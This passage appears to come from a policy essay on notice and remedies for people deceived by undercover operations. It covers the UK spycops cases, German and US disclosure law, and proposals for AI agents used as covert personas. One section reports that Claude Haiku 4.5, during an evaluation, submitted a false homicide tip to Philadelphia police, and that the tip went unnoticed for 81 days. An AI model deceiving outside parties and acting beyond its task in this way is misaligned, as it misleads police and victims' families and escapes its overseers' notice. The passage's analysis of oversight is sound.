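Audits every six months are too infrequent for AI agents. Inspectors should take random samples every week and read the messages as well as the paperwork. When an agency gives a court evidence about what its AI agent said, it should produce the log. In the Agent X case, Witness A had not taken part in the phone calls he described and was repeating a colleague's account. Software would add another unreliable source to a chain of secondhand accounts like this.

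An agency's word fails as a safeguard for AI agents, as it did for Agent X. With human informants, inspectors sometimes have to accept a recollection because nobody made a record. An agency that runs an AI agent can record everything, so inspectors should treat a missing conversation log as a breach in itself.

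## Telling people afterwards, and remedies for those deceived

An inspector may find a breach in an agency's logs that the person deceived doesn't know about. That person can't complain, sue or correct a false belief until somebody tells them about the deception. Newspapers usually reveal their deceptions in the story and researchers reveal theirs in a debriefing, but the police may wait years to tell anyone, or never tell them.

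### What defendants learn

Defendants have the best chance of finding out that they were deceived, because prosecutors often need the undercover officer's evidence. In England and Wales, prosecutors must give the defense any material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defendant's. A judge can let them withhold it to protect an informant's safety or another important public interest. If the trial can't be fair without the material, they must disclose it or drop the case. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not conceal the identity of an informant who was the only other participant in a heroin deal, because his testimony might have supported an entrapment defense.

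These rules work only if the police tell the prosecutors what they have and the prosecutors pass it on. In April 2009, police arrested 114 people over a plan to shut down the coal power station at Ratcliffe-on-Soar. One of them was Mark Kennedy, an undercover officer who had lived among activists for years as Mark Stone and had secretly recorded a planning meeting. A jury convicted 20 of the activists, who argued that they were trying to prevent deaths from climate change. Kennedy's recordings supported that argument, but the defense never received them. The Court of Appeal quashed all 20 convictions in 2011, after activists had unmasked Kennedy themselves.

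Most American defendants plead guilty, and they may learn less than those who go to trial. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that, before a defendant agrees to plead guilty, prosecutors need not hand over evidence that would discredit their witnesses. These rules provide no information to people whom the police deceived but never charged.

### Notice by law

Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure requires notice after an undercover operation even if nobody goes on trial. The authorities must tell the target, anyone else significantly affected, and anyone whose private home the officer entered. The notice must explain that the recipient has two weeks to ask a court to review the operation.

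The authorities may delay notice while it would endanger the investigation, significant assets, or someone's life, health or freedom. They may also delay it to keep using the undercover officer. They must record their reasons, and after 12 months only a court can extend the delay. The court sets the length of each extension, and can permanently excuse the authorities from giving notice if it will almost certainly never become possible. The authorities must withhold notice if another affected person has an overriding interest in secrecy.

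The wish to keep using the officer is the weakest of these grounds, because it can outlast any danger to the case. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected it as a reason not to tell people that police had bugged their homes, but the legislature kept it as a ground in cases involving undercover investigators.

A U.S. federal judge who authorizes a wiretap must ensure that the people named in the order receive notice, normally within 90 days of the wiretap's end. American law has no such rule for people whom an undercover agent has befriended.

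British law imposes no general duty to notify people about undercover operations. Anyone who suspects an operation can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for cases about covert powers, without proving that it happened. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this as a safeguard in a 2010 case about intercepted communications. But a successful undercover officer gives people no reason to suspect him, and when the tribunal rejects a complaint, it normally doesn't reveal whether there was an operation.

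| Situation | Who learns of it | When | Who tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial in England or the US | The defendant | Usually before or during the trial | The prosecutor |
| German undercover operation | The target, people significantly affected, and those whose homes the officer entered | When notice becomes safe; a court must approve delays beyond 12 months | The authorities |
| US federal wiretap | People named in the order, and others if the judge chooses | Normally within 90 days | The court |
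| British undercover operation with no trial | Nobody by right | Possibly never | Nobody, unless an inquiry, a court or the press does |

### The Special Demonstration Squad

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Special Demonstration Squad in July 1968 to gather intelligence about a march against the Vietnam War. The squad lasted 40 years. Its officers and those of a later unit, the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, infiltrated more than 1,000 groups, mostly on the political left.

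The Home Office had to authorize and fund the squad every year, according to the Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023). Letters renewing the funding show that officials knew the squad could embarrass them. The officials do not appear to have asked whether its officers could lawfully enter people's homes under false names, or whether gathering intelligence justified years of false friendship. A police working party endorsed the squad in 1976, but the working party's terms of reference did not cover those questions.

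Investigators recovered about 2,600 of the squad's reports from April 1975 to May 1978. Some 1,400 concerned individuals' identities and lives, and only about 200 covered plans for events that might have affected public order. The inquiry also looked at 13 incidents between 1975 and 1980 that police had handled well because of good advance intelligence, and found evidence that the squad had contributed to that intelligence in six of them.

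Sir John Mitting, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that police could have justified long-term infiltration to prevent or investigate serious crime, or to watch groups that threatened the state. Only three of the groups the squad infiltrated between 1968 and 1982 met either condition. One was Provisional Sinn Féin, the political wing of the IRA, and the other two appear only in a secret version of the report. Mitting accepted that the squad had helped police control demonstrations, but found that police could have achieved much of this with less intrusive methods.

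He also concluded that the squad "would have been brought to a rapid end" if the public had known about its methods. In Bok's terms, the squad failed the publicity test. Its managers believed nobody would discover the use of dead children's identities, even though activists had confronted one officer in 1976 with the death certificate of the child whose name he was using.

### Women who found out for themselves

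Undercover officers deceived women into sexual relationships, some lasting years, and the police did not tell the women afterward. A woman known as "Lisa" spent six years with the officer Mark Kennedy before she found a passport in his real name in 2010. Another, known as "Jacqui," learned from a newspaper in 2012 that her son's father had been an undercover officer. The Metropolitan Police settled with her for £425,000 in 2014.

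By then the force knew of others. The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* describes an internal police report, probably from 2014 or 2015, that listed 24 allegations of sexual relationships against 19 officers. The report acknowledged that some of the women might still not know who their former partners were. The force chose not to tell them and kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who had worked undercover. Campaigners say officers deceived at least 60 women.

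One relationship came to light because a member of the public watched Helen Steel, another deceived woman, give evidence in 2024. That led to a woman the inquiry calls "Olivia." The officer, HN60, had denied having any relationships, first to a police investigation in 2013 and then to the inquiry in 2022. He admitted this one in July 2026.

MI5's reasons for the same policy in the Agent X case are serious during an operation and for some time after it. They are weaker when the unit has closed and a woman wants to know about her own former partner. In 2014 a High Court judge refused to let police keep applying the policy to two officers whose roles were already public. A private notice to the woman could still leak and expose a retired officer, but if he used his cover for sex with her, she has the better claim to protection.

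Telling people years later also depends on whether someone kept the files. Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry* reports that police destroyed records about anti-war campaigners, unions and several individuals before the inquiry. Much of the evidence about the squad's early years survives only because MI5 kept copies of its reports.

### Kate Wilson's case

Kate Wilson, an environmental activist, had a relationship with Kennedy from 2003 to 2005 and remained his friend. She learned that he was a police officer when other activists exposed him in 2010, and she took her case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

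In September 2021 the tribunal ruled that the police had violated her rights to a private life, free expression, free association, equal treatment and freedom from degrading treatment. Senior officers had approved Kennedy's deployment under RIPA, but the tribunal found serious flaws in those approvals and no adequate justification for the intrusion on her. It also found that Kennedy's supervisors had known about the relationship, chosen not to know, or negligently missed obvious signs.

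The tribunal declared each violation and, in January 2022, awarded Wilson about £229,000. The declarations mattered as much as the money because they recorded that the fault went beyond one dishonest officer. But the award came 18 years after the relationship began. The tribunal normally expects a complaint within a year of the events, so anyone who learns of the deception as late as Wilson did needs an extension. A fairer rule would start the one-year period when the person receives notice of the deception.

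### An inquiry that may not finish

The government announced the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015 and expected a report within about three years. In September 2026 the inquiry finished hearing open oral evidence about the Special Demonstration Squad. The Justice Gap puts its cost at £145 million. It has not yet heard the evidence on the later unit, which employed Kennedy, or on other undercover policing. After that, it plans to examine current practice and recommend changes, according to its *About the Inquiry*.

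On 16 July 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation on whether the inquiry should do this remaining work in its present form. The official notice, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), excludes the parts about the Special Demonstration Squad. The Home Office called Mitting's planned retirement in 2027 "an opportune moment to reflect" on whether other approaches might bring accountability and reform sooner, according to the Camden New Journal's *Campaigners fear 'spy cops' inquiry may be shut down*.

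Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026) reports that the Home Office suggested a narrower statutory inquiry, a review without statutory powers, or voluntary disclosure by the police to victims. Voluntary disclosure would let the police decide whether to tell victims, and they had already chosen not to tell some of the women.

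The barrister Pete Weatherby, who represents many of the people the police spied on, agrees that the inquiry has taken too long. But he argues in *Submissions on Consultation* (2026) that its statutory status didn't cause the delay. A statutory inquiry can compel witnesses and demand documents, and a review without those powers would still have to cover the same subject. In 2019 his side asked Mitting to make public bodies explain their positions and volunteer evidence early, but Mitting declined. Weatherby believes the inquiry would have finished by now if Mitting had agreed. That is hard to prove, but the past conduct of the police gives little reason to expect them to cooperate more without compulsion.

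Other objections concern fairness. In its *statement on home office consultation on future of spycops inquiry*, Police Spies Out of Lives complains that the Home Office launched the consultation just before the school holidays, while the inquiry was hearing from the squad's managers. The Home Office later extended the deadline by a month, to 20 September. Kellys Solicitors (2026) formally objected to every proposed change on behalf of the non-state participants and their lawyers.

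Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance counted 2,690 letters to the Home Office, all against curtailing the inquiry. The count doesn't measure public opinion, because campaigners had urged supporters to boycott the official questionnaire and write letters instead. They have a stronger complaint that Lord Hanson, the minister overseeing the consultation, has a conflict of interest. He was policing minister in 2009, while Kennedy was deceiving Lisa, and the part of the inquiry that might be cut covers that period. The Home Office had not published its response when the campaigners published their count on 9 November.

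### The Philadelphia tip

Nobody authorized the deception that Claude attempted on the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a police website about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*. The site filtered the tip as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

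Anthropic discovered the false tip and notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)). Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met the company's representatives. The officials called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable," and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families."

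On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and similar cases. The company said that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic was right about the impact, but in Philadelphia that was largely because of a spam filter it didn't control. A plausible tip could have taken detectives away from real leads or raised a family's hopes.

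The 81 days include two delays, one before Anthropic found the tip and another before it told the police. An operator should address the first with better monitoring, such as an alert whenever a model submits a form to an outside website, and the second with a deadline for notifying the police. It should also record the dates of the act, its discovery and the notice, so that others can tell which part was slow. There was no investigation to protect here, so Anthropic had no good reason to wait once it had confirmed the facts.

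Discovery can take even longer. One of the four break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August.

### What automatic notice can and can't do

An AI agent's log lists every account it wrote to, whereas a police force has to reconstruct whom an officer met. In the earlier forum example, 50 of 10,000 members offered to sell weapons to police software. When the operation ended, the system could notify the other 9,950. Each notice would give the persona's name, the dates, the force responsible, a copy of the conversation and instructions for complaining.

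Many recipients would think this notice was a scam, because it says that the police have secretly been talking to them and asks them to respond. It should therefore contain no links. It could instead give a reference number for recipients to enter on the force's official website, which they would find themselves, or read out over the phone.

Some people will not get a notice. If one account in ten has closed, 995 of the 9,950 will miss it. So will members who read the persona's posts without replying, and people whom others discussed with it. Identifying anonymous people to apologize for spying on them would intrude on them again. It is better for the police to send the notice to the account and publish the persona's name, as the Undercover Policing Inquiry has published many officers' cover names. People who remember the name can then come forward.

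Notifying people can also put someone in danger. A trafficking victim may share a phone with the man who controls her, and a message about her conversation with the police could get her beaten. Before the system sends anything, a person should check conversations that mention violence or coercion and find a safer way to reach anyone at risk.

Early notice may ruin an investigation even if it goes only to people the police don't suspect. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of posting the notice on the forum, 300 notices give a 95 percent chance that at least one of them will. The police would have to send all 9,950 notices together, after arresting the suspects or dropping the case. A clinic regulator, by contrast, has no reason to wait once the survey is over.

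### Whether mass notice breeds distrust

Sending nearly 10,000 notices would make many forum members more suspicious of strangers, much as Epley and Huff's students became more suspicious of experiments. But the members' suspicion would be justified, because the forum did contain undisclosed police software. Without the notices, they would keep their trust only because they didn't know about the software.

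Some evidence suggests that an organization can give people bad news without destroying their trust in it. In a 2016 survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, only 11 percent of people who had received notice of a data breach stopped dealing with the company. The comparison is imperfect because hackers usually cause a breach, whereas an organization that discloses its own deception is responsible for it.

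People who get such notices every month may stop reading them, so individual notices should go only to those who disclosed something private, changed a decision or talked with the agent at length. For shorter contacts, the principal could publish the totals and let people check whether an agent had written to their accounts. Having to notify people would also restrain principals, because a commander who knows that 9,950 people will eventually hear from him has a reason to approach fewer.

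### Compensation for small deceptions

Wilson's award reflected years of serious harm, whereas each test call in the clinic example costs about $1.33 of a receptionist's time. A million such calls would cost clinics more than $1.3 million in total, but no single clinic would have enough reason to sue.

One remedy is a fixed payment that doesn't require proof of loss. The American robocall law lets people claim $500 for certain unlawful calls, and a court can triple the sum if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. At $500 each, 2,000 unlawful calls would cost the caller $1 million, hundreds of times the value of the staff time lost. Payments that large deter callers, but they could also bankrupt a contractor over a configuration error.

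British courts have been reluctant to award compensation to a group without proof of what each person lost. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to let one man claim compensation for more than four million iPhone users without such proof. An AI agent's logs would help because they record what it said to each person, but they can't show how much that person suffered.

Principals shouldn't have to compensate everyone they deceive within the rules, since a lawful mystery call does the clinic no legal wrong. When a contact breaks the rules, the principal could automatically send a modest fixed payment with the notice. If the payments would cost more to deliver than they are worth, the principal could instead pay the total to a fund for the affected group, such as one that helps patients find appointments. Anyone with a serious loss should still be able to sue for the full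 amount.

Other remedies are often more useful than money. A patient who lost an appointment needs another one, and a person whose private messages were improperly obtained by an agent may want the principal to delete them. The principal should keep a sealed copy until the time for complaints has passed, then delete it, and should never use the messages to train a model.

### Setting the date in advance

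Delayed disclosure lets an operation stay secret while it runs but fixes the date of notice before it starts. For example, an approval might require notice one year after the agent's last contact. The system would add each person to an encrypted list as it worked, and an independent inspector would hold a copy and a key. On that date, the inspector would send the notices unless a judge had postponed them.

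To get a postponement, the agency would have to identify the people affected, explain how notifying them would cause harm, and propose a new date. German law also requires a court's approval for delays beyond a year, but the authorities still have to send the notice, whereas under delayed disclosure people learn the truth if the agency does nothing. The agency also can't prevent notice by destroying its files, because the inspector holds the list from the beginning.

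Under a 2009 executive order, the United States already declassifies most historically valuable classified records automatically after 25 years, with exceptions that include the identities of human sources. That wait is too long to help someone who wants to challenge a police operation while the witnesses still remember it.

Timed-release encryption, which locks a message until a set day and then lets anyone open it, could make the date impossible to change. That would be too rigid here, because a judge couldn't stop the release if an informant's life was still at risk. The inspector's key gives most of that protection against the agency and still allows a delay in an emergency.

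Judges could still undermine the system by approving every postponement. A statute could limit the total delay to five years unless disclosure would endanger a person, and require the inspector to publish the number of overdue notices. The public could then tell from a large backlog that the fixed dates had stopped working.

### What carries over to AI agents

The rules of trial disclosure apply unchanged when an AI agent gathers the evidence. Prosecutors should give the defense the full conversation, the agent's instructions and any test results that might help the defendant. They should do so before a guilty plea as well as before a trial, since the records already exist and are easy to copy.

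Germany's notice rule needs a clearer threshold, because a prosecutor can judge whether an operation significantly affected each of a dozen acquaintances but not each of 10,000 strangers. The approval for an operation should define in advance which contacts require an individual notice, based on how long the contact lasted and what the person revealed.

A policy of neither confirming nor denying is much harder to defend when the undercover agent is software, because the policy exists mainly to keep human sources alive. An agency may still need silence to protect a human informant who worked alongside the software, but it should have to name that risk to a judge. The German exception for keeping an officer in use also fails for software, because an agency can replace an exposed persona in minutes, whereas an exposed officer may lose a career's worth of cover.
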